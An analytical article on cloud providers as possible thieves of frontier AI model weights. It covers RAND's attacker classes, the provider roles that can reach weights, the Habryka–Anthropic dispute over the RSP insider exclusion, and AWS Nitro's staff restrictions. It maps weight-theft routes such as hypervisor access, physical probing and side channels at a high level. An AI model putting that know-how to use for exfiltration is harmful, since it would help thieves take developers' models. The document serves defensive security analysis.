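# Cloud providers as threat actors: hosting frontier model weights on machines someone else controls

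## Where model weights sit in a cloud and who can reach them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes of storage, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. The developers OpenAI and Anthropic, which train two of the leading families of models, keep and run their weights largely on machines owned or run by cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. These machines must have the weights in readable form to use them, so a developer has to know which of the provider's people and systems could take a copy. Several providers also invest in the developers, resell their models or train rival ones, which makes the question more awkward.

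### Why a copy is worth stealing

Training a frontier model costs far more than running it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American policy research organisation RAND cites a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model. A thief who holds the weights skips the data collection, the research and the training run. The thief still needs some computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), though RAND notes that the thief might infer the architecture from the weights. Once the thief can run the model, the developer cannot refuse the thief's requests or even see them.

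The victim may not find out, because an intruder can copy the weights and leave the original file unchanged, as the trade publication SecurityWeek noted in its coverage of RAND's work. The file's size helps the defender a little, since terabytes are harder to move unnoticed than a design an engineer can memorise, but an ordinary ten-gigabit data-centre link can carry one terabyte in about thirteen minutes.

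### From storage to the accelerator

After training a model, the developer saves the weights as an encrypted file in a storage service, often the cloud provider's own. Stray copies may exist elsewhere. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected developers to reduce this.

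The key that decrypts the weights file is stored separately, in a key service that releases keys to approved requesters. When a server starts up to run the model, the developer's software on that server presents its identity. The provider's control plane (its systems for creating machines, granting permissions and managing keys) checks what that identity is allowed to do, and the key service releases the key only if the identity has permission. The developer can also require attestation, a statement signed by the hardware of which code and configuration it is running, before the key is released.

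The file then crosses the provider's network, usually under a further layer of encryption, into the server's working memory (host memory), where the software decrypts it. The weights travel from there over PCIe, the standard connection between a server's main processor and its add-on chips, into the memory of the accelerators, which are the GPUs or similar chips that do the arithmetic. Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so the software spreads the weights over many, and data passes constantly between chips and between racks.

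*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes accelerator memory in a running service as a stable, read-only store, because the software loads the weights once, at start-up, and the chips then read them for every piece of output until someone shuts the service down. The weights may stay in the same place through millions of requests. During training, the weights keep changing, and the developer tends to confine them to a few closely managed clusters. A thief who can read accelerator memory therefore has more time to copy the weights, and more sites to choose from, once the model is on sale.

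Encryption at rest protects the stored file, and encryption in transit protects it on the network. Neither protects the weights in use, because the chips compute on the unencrypted numbers. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, lists the software that can normally read a running server's memory: the operating system, the provider's administrative tools, and the hypervisor, which divides one physical machine among several virtual machines. Anyone who runs or breaks into one of these can read whatever is in that memory, including the weights.

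Confidential computing is meant to close this gap with hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated from the host during processing. The processing happens in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that the host's software cannot read. Although the technique is available, Jain and colleagues report that most inference (running a trained model) is still done without it. They attribute this to the delay it adds, which they estimate at roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

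### Who controls each layer

When a developer rents machines and runs its own software on them, control divides roughly as follows.

| Layer | Who controls it | What that control offers a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Building | The provider, or a landlord who leases to it | Physical access to servers and cables |
| Hardware (servers, accelerators, the links between them, the network) | The provider | A place to attach a probe; readable traffic on any unencrypted link |
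| Hypervisor | The provider | The memory of the virtual machines on that server, unless a TEE shields it |
| Control plane | The provider runs it; the developer sets its own permissions within it | The power to grant access or to copy a disk |
| Key service | The provider, unless the developer runs its own | The key to the stored file |
| Serving software | The developer | The weights themselves, in plain form |

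Some customers rent "bare metal", a whole physical server with no provider hypervisor beneath their software. This removes only one of the provider rows in the table.

The developer fully controls only the bottom row, and researchers disagree about which of the layers above it to trust. Jain and colleagues trust the virtual machine, its operating system and the accelerators' drivers, but not the physical hardware or neighbouring machines. They explicitly exclude an attacker who has fully compromised the hypervisor, since such an attacker would defeat their software defence. That limit is sensible for their purposes, but it means their defence does not address a provider that uses its own hypervisor to attack a customer.

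### Three arrangements

The table describes the first arrangement, in which the developer rents machines and runs the model itself. Anthropic does this on a large scale. It has written its own coordination layer to spread work over Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays *Fortune*'s reading of the company's prospectus. Using a variety of chips lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier. It can also increase the number of places where a readable copy of the weights exists, and elsiejang1 concludes that the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them.

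In the second arrangement, the provider sells the model through its own service. The end customer signs in to the provider's platform, pays the provider and works under its access rules. If the model runs inside that platform, the provider may also operate the serving software. The developer then loses some or all control of the item in the bottom row of the table, depending on the product. A listing in a provider's online marketplace does not by itself show that the model runs on that provider's platform, because a marketplace can sell access to a model that runs elsewhere. Haranas (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy* that OpenAI opened sales offers on the Amazon, Google and Oracle marketplaces in 2026.

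In the third arrangement, one company is both provider and developer. Google runs its Gemini models on its own chips in its own cloud, so nobody outside Google has to handle the weights. The staff who maintain the machines are then the developer's own insiders, who could misuse the access their jobs give them. Such a company can still be another developer's provider, as Google is.

A single model can be in more than one of these arrangements at once, and the hardware row of the table can involve more than one firm. Oracle plans to offer Google's TPUs and OpenAI's Jalapeño chip in its cloud, according to NDTV Profit's *Oracle Adds OpenAI's ChatGPT, Codex To Business Apps*. A model could soon run in one firm's data centre on a chip that a second firm designed, while a third firm owns the weights.

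### Who hosts whom in late 2026

OpenAI was closely tied to Microsoft in its early years, and Microsoft held an exclusive licence to its technology until April 2026. A day after that exclusivity ended, Amazon announced that it would host OpenAI's models, and Google followed in October. Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) quotes OpenAI's post on the Google agreement, which lets Google Cloud's customers buy OpenAI's models through its "model garden". The first three models are in private preview there, alongside Google's competing Gemini, and OpenAI says Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner, as CoinGape's *OpenAI To Bring AI Models To Google Cloud* reports.

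Those deals concern sales, but OpenAI also relies on companies further from the centre of the market for training and raw capacity. It trained its flagship, Astra, at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, according to *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* from the Russian trade site ServerNews. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that OpenAI agreed in November to take 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity over six years from TensorWave, a much smaller provider.

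Anthropic has had agreements with all three of the largest American clouds since November 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to pay them at least $276.2 billion, with $121.3 billion going to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, although payments fall due only as the providers deliver it. Such commitments make it hard to leave a provider, because a developer that lost confidence in its host could move its weights out but would still have to pay.

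Anthropic also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, whose AI subsidiary (formerly xAI) makes Grok, a direct competitor of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion there through 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, and in May it took over the full capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. These ties are looser than those with its other hosts, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end, in January and March 2027. SpaceX also appears to depend on Anthropic. It attributed 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue to a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic. A host with that much income at stake has a strong commercial reason not to be caught stealing, whatever its interest in a rival's model.

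Cloud providers and AI developers are also linked by investment. Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic. According to the companies' announcements, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and a month later agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Oracle is an investor in Stargate, its data-centre project with OpenAI. RAND treats investment as a possible route to the weights because an investor can, for example, press a company into a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access. No public evidence suggests that any of these investors has tried this.

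Anthropic has begun to reduce its exposure by leasing chips itself and placing them in dedicated data centres that other firms operate for it, a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct. UA.News reports that the aim is to depend less on suppliers that also compete with Anthropic.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Developers and their critics mostly discuss weight security in terms from the 2024 RAND report. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the class with the same number. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the five class definitions unchanged.

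| Class | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own attack tools, no access to the target | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the target | SL3 |
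| OC3, insiders | Far fewer resources and less expertise | Not specified | Significant access to sensitive systems | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades | SL5 |

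SL1 requires little more than good security habits, and a commercial cloud data centre meets its physical security requirement. SL2 adds proper key management and a limited number of monitored copies, but does not address insiders. RAND addresses them at SL3, where it calls for fewer people with access to the weights, dedicated devices to hold them, and software interfaces that make copying difficult. It also calls for two independent layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

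An SL4 system should withstand most ordinary operations by state agencies, the kind that the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred times a year. The number of independent security layers rises to four. At the critical points, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware, and it calls for confidential computing, hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data, and the vetting of investors. RAND says these measures may change how data centres are set up. A tenant (a customer whose work runs on the provider's shared machines) cannot make such changes alone.

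RAND says that systems at the lower levels can "likely" thwart their attackers, but it makes a weaker claim for SL5, that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the handful of operations that the strongest states care about most. An SL5 system needs eight independent layers, and apart from the copies in production, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this. RAND's later study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, argues that proven technology is already enough for one part of the problem, building a highly secure facility to run models, provided that users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

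The specialists RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but SL4 and SL5 rest on contested judgement. Views on those two levels ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would already stop everyone to the belief that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The specialists overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though RAND said it was not yet ready for production. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reported that experts from industry, government and civil society ranked implementing it fourth in importance among the tasks facing the field.

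A cloud provider does not fit neatly into any of RAND's five classes of attacker. RAND ranks attackers mainly by their people, money and tools, and treats inside access as something a poorly resourced individual has. But a large provider employs thousands of engineers and already runs the hypervisor, the control plane and often the key service. The closest match is "vendors with access to information", which appears under supply chain attacks in RAND's list of 38 attack methods.

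## Deciding who at the provider counts as an attacker

RAND's classes fit a cloud provider badly partly because a company contains many possible attackers. A technician who replaces failed memory modules and an executive who wants a copy of a rival's model both work for the provider, but a defence that stops one may not stop the other. A developer deciding whether to trust its host therefore has to assess people in different jobs separately, by what they can access, why they would want the weights, how capable they are and how likely they are to be caught.

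### Six actors behind one name

The table below covers four kinds of employee, from data hall staff to executives. It also covers an outsider who has broken into the provider, because that person gains the victim's access, and a provider acting on a government's orders.

| Actor | Access | Motive | Capability | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician with physical access | Servers, cables and memory modules, but no login to the software on them | Money, a grievance, pressure from a third party | Low alone; much higher with specialist equipment and a backer | Fairly high, if someone reviews badge records, cameras and unexplained outages |
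| Administrator of host software | The hypervisor and the host's operating system, and so the memory of running virtual machines unless a TEE shields it | As for the technician | High; knows the systems and often how they log activity | Moderate; depends on whether a colleague checks the logs |
| Control-plane staff | Permissions, copies of disks, sometimes the release of keys | As for the technician | Moderate; the system's ordinary functions do most of the work | Moderate; the systems record each change, but a theft can pass for routine support |
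| Executive who orders theft | Everything above, through subordinates | A rival's model, to study, copy or train on | High; can use the company's own security engineers | Low from the provider's controls, which the executive can order staff to disable; higher from the staff who must take part |
| Outsider who has compromised the provider | Whatever the stolen account or machine can reach | Espionage, extortion, resale | From a crime syndicate (OC3) to a leading state (OC5) | Varies with skill; provider and developer both want to find the intruder |
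| Provider acting under a state order | Everything the provider has | A legal duty for the provider; intelligence or security for the state | The provider's, plus the state's | Low, especially if the order forbids the provider to tell its customer |

The entries are judgements rather than rates calculated from past cases, because there is no public record of provider staff stealing a frontier model's weights.

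The chance of detection depends heavily on whether the provider's security team is working against the attacker. If a technician steals for money or an outsider breaks in, the provider is a victim too. It stands to lose its customers' trust, and its cameras, badge records and logs help protect the developer even if the developer never sees them. If an executive orders the theft or a government compels it, the attacker controls those records. The developer then needs either evidence it can check without the provider's help, such as hardware attestation, or a whistleblower on the provider's staff.

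Unlike a lone administrator, an executive who wants to steal the weights has to involve engineers, because executives rarely touch servers. Any of those engineers could refuse the order or report it. If the company then uses the weights, the people who run or study the stolen model may also ask where it came from. Hosts also differ in motive. Google and SpaceX sell models that compete with Claude and could use a copy themselves, while a host that trains no models would have to find a buyer.

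These actors can also work together. A technician acting alone would struggle to read the memory of a running server, but one recruited by a state agency can use the agency's equipment and specialists. A criminal group that steals an administrator's credentials combines the administrator's access with its own tools and staff. Neither attacker is the poorly resourced insider that RAND describes.

### One company in two roles

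Designers of security software face a similar question when they decide which parts of a rented system they can trust. *C8s*, by Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), describes a system for running sensitive work, including AI models, on machines that belong to someone else. It builds on Kubernetes, a widely used program that spreads work over a cluster of machines. All three authors work for Confidential.ai, which develops C8s.

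Designs that run the workload in a trusted execution environment (TEE) assign trust by role. The chip makers are trusted, as are the code inside the TEE once the hardware has measured it and a service that checks those measurements before it releases keys. The hypervisor, the host's operating system and drivers, the network, the storage and the control plane that schedules the work are untrusted. The administrators of the organisation that runs the workload are also untrusted, so the protection does not depend on the honesty of the customer's own staff.

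Asad and colleagues also trust the "physical hardware host", which installs the machines and connects the cables. They acknowledge that in a public cloud this is usually the same company that runs the hypervisor. They trust that company with the hardware but explicitly distrust it as operator of the hypervisor, because current TEEs are vulnerable to someone who can attach equipment to a running machine, as researchers showed in several attacks in 2024 and 2025. They therefore exclude physical attacks from C8s's guarantees.

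Of the people in the table, this split covers the administrator of host software, the control-plane staff, and an outsider who reaches their systems over the network, but it leaves out the technician. Even against the people it covers, protection is incomplete because C8s does not fully prevent side-channel attacks, in which the host infers secrets from timing or patterns of memory access.

That is a sensible place to draw the line as long as different people hold the two jobs. An administrator may work hundreds of miles from the data hall and have no badge to enter it, and the technician who works there has no administrator credentials. The line does not protect against an executive with authority over both departments, who can tell staff to open the hardware and alter the hypervisor on the same day. A government order addressed to the whole company has the same effect.

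*CloakLM* relies on an intact hypervisor, so it excludes almost the opposite half of the provider from its threat model. Each design is reasonable for the attackers it addresses, but neither promises protection against an executive who commands both departments. A developer who reads that a product "does not trust the cloud provider" should therefore check which of the provider's roles the designers meant.

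### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

The most detailed public argument about how to classify a host concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Early versions tied model capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

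The dispute is about the ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covered hacktivists, terrorists, several kinds of criminal group, "corporate espionage teams", "internal employees", and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws.

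A footnote attached to "internal employees" narrowed the promise further. Anthropic would defend against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process the weights. It would not promise to stop "sophisticated" insiders, who have "persistent access or can request time-limited access to systems that process model weights". It also excluded state-compromised insiders.

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders was new in version 2.2. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes it as a minor revision to a footnote, which had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company explains that the weapons scenario behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's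 refusals) than from theft. It added that the relatively small number of employees who might be able to steal a model did not change the risk much.

Anthropic also committed to documenting how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards, and to restricting deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it met the standard. If the standard covered theft by a host and Anthropic could not prevent such theft, the policy would therefore have required the company to hold back its own products.

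### Habryka's case that Anthropic was in breach

Oliver Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this was the position Anthropic was in. Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. He published the post in November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia. The argument has five steps:

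1. Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for teams at Google, Amazon or Microsoft. "Insiders", in his reading, are people who work at Anthropic. The exemption for about ten extremely capable groups does not fit either, because a host would need neither state backing nor unknown software flaws, and a list that included Amazon and Google would be hard to keep to ten.
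2. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres that belong to the three hosts. He inferred this from the number of regions in which they offer Claude.
3. A senior executive at a host could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to those machines. Anthropic probably has no cameras there and no access records that the host could not falsify. Even if it had them, it could hardly confirm that the host was telling the truth about where the machines were.
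4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine without much difficulty. As evidence, he cited a paper in which Anthropic itself describes what would make such extraction much harder, and wrote that most of those measures were not yet standard practice in data centres.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its own policy.

Habryka's complaint was that Anthropic had broken a promise, and he wanted to know whether the policy constrained the company at all. He did not think the choice of hosts was especially reckless, and he was not sure whether good security at Anthropic would be good or bad for the world.

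In November 2025, Claude's listing in Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for AI models, was weaker evidence for step 2 in Microsoft's case than Habryka supposed. He took it to mean that the weights had gone to a large number of Microsoft data centres. Verdict, a business technology publication, reports that the earlier Foundry Preview is still available under a new name, "hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes the option of running the model on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure as new with general availability, which Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported on 30 June 2026. In a postscript, Habryka guessed that the Microsoft deal also exposed Claude to weaker attackers. He said he was not confident of this guess, which relied on the same assumption about where the weights were.

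By mid-2026, the premise held for Microsoft, although Microsoft says that Anthropic operates the inference on Azure. Microsoft still controls the building, the hardware and the layers beneath Anthropic's software, so its technicians and administrators remain possible attackers. But its staff should have less need for authorised access to the weights than if Microsoft ran the serving software itself.

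### How likely would a host be to try?

Habryka thought theft by a host was unlikely. He guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had a team capable of it, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year.

The 6 per cent is the chance of a decision to try, so the chance of a successful theft would be lower. Multiplying the two figures would not give that chance, because the 6 per cent already partly reflects capability. A company without a capable team would be less likely to think an attempt worthwhile. His estimate also predates Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX, so it excludes that host.

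In an argument on Twitter, Habryka gave hypothetical conditions under which stealing Claude's weights might look profitable to Microsoft: 30 per cent of its share price depends on having the best model, the theft raises its chance of having that model by ten percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent. The expected gain is then 0.30 × 0.10, or 3 per cent of the company's value. The theft is profitable on average if getting caught would cost less than 0.03 ÷ 0.10, or 30 per cent of that value. Habryka agreed that the theft looked like a bad bet at the time.

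Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, replied that the loss would far exceed any possible gain and that the executives responsible would face prison. The point about prison is stronger, because shareholders would collect most of the gain while the executive who gave the order would serve the sentence. Habryka answered that executives under pressure sometimes commit serious crimes anyway, citing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. That example shows that a large company can commit a fraud that looks irrational from outside, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often this happens.

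### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that ASL-3 protections applied in all of Anthropic's deployment environments, including cloud environments, and that the company had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He would not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights even with a senior executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

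The two answers are compatible because Anthropic applied one standard everywhere, and that standard did not cover everyone who might steal from the company. Anthropic did not claim to be safe from its hosts' executives, though a reader who saw only the first answer could easily conclude that it did.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, wrote more directly that the scenario was outside the scope of the RSP. He doubted that the hosts had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. His main concern at ASL-3 was individual terrorists and small groups. He thought that security that kept out most opportunistic attackers was enough to address that concern, and that theft by a host would not add much to the risk.

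Karnofsky defended the broad meaning of "insider" by citing a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He thought people with authorised access formed a natural category because they are hard to defend against for the same reasons, and because a company has its own interest in vetting them and keeping their number small.

Habryka replied that he had discussed the wording with between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and that none had read it Karnofsky's way. He also quoted answers from Claude and Gemini, which are weak evidence of what Anthropic meant. Another commenter found mixed support in RAND's 2024 report. One passage gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which suggests that others might count, but almost everywhere else the report mentions only employees.

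### How many people the exclusion covers

Habryka estimated that "sophisticated insiders" would number 2,000 to 3,000 if the term included the hosts' staff. He and the people he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. The difference matters because Anthropic had justified excluding this group partly by the small number of people who might be able to steal a model.

Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and he expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber the outsiders who met the definition. He and Habryka turned out to be counting different people. Anthropic's footnote refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, which a data-centre technician arguably has. Karnofsky meant authorised access to the weights themselves, which hardly any technician would have. He said he did not know why the footnote used the broader wording.

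This narrowed the exclusion considerably. Karnofsky also said he considered partner employees in scope if they had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought the claim unlikely to be true, and the exchange ended there.

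The table shows what each reading of "insider" does to the six actors.

| Actor | "Insider" means Anthropic's own staff | "Insider" includes people at a host with authorised access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | Named on neither list if acting alone | In scope, because the job carries no authorised access to the weights |
| Administrator of host software; control-plane staff | Named on neither list if acting alone | Out of scope if the job carries authorised access to the weights; otherwise in scope |
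| Executive who orders theft | In scope, as the head of a corporate espionage team | Out of scope, according to Karnofsky |
| Outsider who has compromised the provider | Criminals in scope; a state that targets Anthropic out of scope | The same |
| Provider acting under a state order | Out of scope if the state is after Anthropic's weights in particular | The same |

Habryka's narrow reading also has a gap, because a dishonest Amazon administrator who steals for personal profit is neither an Anthropic employee nor a corporate espionage team. Nothing on the list covers that person, though the general promise of protection against "most attackers" might.

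Another commenter objected that the broad reading can also weaken the promise to defend against outsiders. Organised criminals commonly hack an employee and use that employee's access. Criminal groups are in scope, but if Anthropic's defences need not withstand people with access to the weights, they may not withstand a criminal group that has taken over such a person's account.

Habryka has the better case on the wording. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", referred to "employees" again when it explained the change, and promised to meet the standard in its partners' environments. Karnofsky makes a good point about the standard's purpose, because a copy of Claude at Google would not do much to help a terrorist build a weapon. But Anthropic had expressed its promise as a list of attackers that included corporate espionage teams. Few such teams have anything to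 do with terrorism, so a reader had no reason to think the list covered only thieves who might build weapons.

### Whether physical access is enough

Anthropic's replies do not settle step 4, the claim that a competent team with physical access to the machine could get the weights out. One commenter rejected the claim, citing AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can read customer data. The commenter said the same was true of any competently run provider, and accused Habryka of confusing being near a machine with having access to its data. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of success, and that Anthropic would not have written a paper on the missing protections if data centres already had them.

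Habryka and the commenter were partly talking about different actors. The AWS design is relevant to administrators and control-plane staff, who reach a server through its software. It is much less reassuring about a team that can physically open the server. The commenter also offered no evidence about Google or Microsoft. Habryka relied mainly on general experience of hardware security and on what Anthropic's paper implied, and he had not examined a rack that ran Claude.

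A critic had made this objection to Habryka at more length in an earlier discussion on the same forum. The critic argued that the hosts have many safeguards besides encryption, and that they know how to guard against their own staff because they run classified systems for the American government. Habryka answered that, as far as he knew, Claude ran in ordinary data centres and not only in the classified ones. He offered a bet at two-to-one odds that an independent expert would not think Anthropic safe from senior people at its hosts. He could not rule out that Anthropic had negotiated special arrangements, and Clinton later refused to discuss partnerships, which left that possibility open.

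Anthropic's replies show that it did not intend to promise protection against a theft ordered by a host's executives, but they leave open whether it was protected against theft by a host's technician. Karnofsky counted such a technician as in scope, so even under Anthropic's own reading, whether the breach Habryka alleged occurred depends on whether Anthropic had that protection.

### How later versions treat hosts

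In version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, Anthropic had clarified which attackers were in and out of scope for ASL-3. After the exchange with Habryka, Karnofsky said he would argue for clarifying or revising the point about insiders in the next version. He also said he had come to doubt whether such specific detail belonged in the policy. Anthropic removed the detail when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026.

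Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, no longer lists attackers and does not mention cloud hosts. It also drops the clause about partners' environments. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but no longer specifies whom they should stop. The policy instead describes what a developer should be able to argue about each level of risk. Anthropic presents these arguments as recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

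If a model could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the recommendation is for its developer to show that stolen weights would not make individuals or relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require precautions against "opportunistic theft". The recommendation is close to the position Karnofsky took in 2025. It appears to leave out theft planned by Google's or Amazon's management, since that would hardly be opportunistic.

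Anthropic recommends a higher standard, roughly in line with RAND's SL4, for models that could stand in for rare weapons experts or automate the work of large research teams. It adds a condition that could apply to several hosts: the defences should match the strongest plausible attackers who are *not* bound by a credible safety regime for the industry. For automated research, it says explicitly that companies under such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights.

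Google, which is both a host and a developer, could stop counting as an attacker in this way. The reasoning makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, because a company under strict safety rules would have to apply them to a stolen model too. It is less reassuring to a developer that wants to protect its investment, because a safety regime would not necessarily stop a host from studying a competitor's design. Anthropic also describes such a regime as one that governments or independent bodies have yet to build.

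The word "insider" remains undefined. For automated research, Anthropic recommends controls on "employees and contractors", including the chief executive, so that even a malicious insider with the greatest access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. A hypervisor administrator at a cloud company is not an employee of the developer, and whether "contractor" covers that person is as debatable as whether "insider" did in 2025.

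Hosting arrangements can still come under the policy through contract review. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its security measures, but it may redact details about the organisations it works with, which could include what it requires of its hosts.

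Habryka had suggested three fixes for version 2.2. His first choice was an explicit exemption for the major cloud providers. Failing that, he wanted a different word for the people Anthropic meant to exclude, or at the very least a clear definition of "insider". Anthropic adopted none of these. It also removed the commitment he accused it of breaking, so the current policy contains no specific promise about hosts that outsiders can use to check the company's conduct.

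## Limiting what the provider's staff can reach

Anthropic no longer discloses in its policy how far it protects Claude from a host's employees, but the hosts publish a fair amount about how they restrict those employees. A provider can build its machines so that staff have no means of reading what a customer runs on them, or it can keep a means of access and require approval each time an employee uses it. AWS says it has removed the means of access, while Microsoft and Google let customers approve or refuse individual requests. A provider can also do both. Google Cloud says that its staff cannot access customer data by default, so customer approval governs only the exceptions.

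### AWS's Nitro System

Typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to a server. AWS designed its Nitro System without that access. According to AWS (2024), every machine that its computing rental service, EC2, has launched since the start of 2018 runs on Nitro.

Nitro has three main parts. Cards designed by AWS control the server and handle its storage and network traffic, separately from the main board that runs the customer's work. A security chip protects the server's firmware (its built-in, low-level software) from unauthorised changes. A stripped-down hypervisor shares out memory and processor time, and has no account that a person could log in to.

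AWS still has to maintain these servers. Its administrators do so through a limited set of APIs, which are interfaces that accept only specific requests. AWS says this applies even to staff with the highest privileges. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of a review by the British security firm NCC Group, describe how the system handles a request:

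1. The administrator obtains a digital token, which shows who the administrator is and which machines the request may affect. It expires after a short time.
2. The server checks the administrator's permission before it acts. Quotas limit how many machines one person could harm by misusing valid permissions.
3. The system logs every request, including those it refuses, and AWS monitors the log for suspicious patterns.
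4. The server carries out the task. None of the APIs can return a customer's data, weaken its protection or move it to a place where staff could read it.

Administrators cannot bypass these limits by installing their own tools, because the servers run only tested and signed software from an approved distribution service. Nitro also has no emergency procedure that overrides the limits. This makes some faults harder to fix. If AWS staff cannot diagnose a subtle problem from outside the server, they have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware.

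A rogue administrator could still cause trouble, but Redford and Kuan compare the likely effect to a minor hardware failure. The same limits apply to an intruder who steals an administrator's credentials. The protection for stored data covers only encrypted disks, and AWS also lets customers choose unencrypted ones.

### What NCC Group checked

AWS hired NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022 to review its Nitro System. NCC carried out the review in the first quarter of 2023 and released it on 3 May 2023 (Redford, *Public Report*, 2023). The review assessed seven claims, which AWS vice-president Liguori lists in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. Four are that AWS employees cannot log in to the host, reach customer content through an administrative API, read content on encrypted disks, or read encrypted traffic on the network. The other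 three are that the APIs always check a user's identity and permissions, that the system always logs API use, and that only tested and signed software can run on the hosts.

Redford and Kuan concluded that Nitro's design fully supported all seven claims. They interviewed the engineers who built Nitro, including its lead developer, and read detailed internal documents. They considered what a malicious administrator or a malicious Nitro developer could do, and looked for other ways into the servers.

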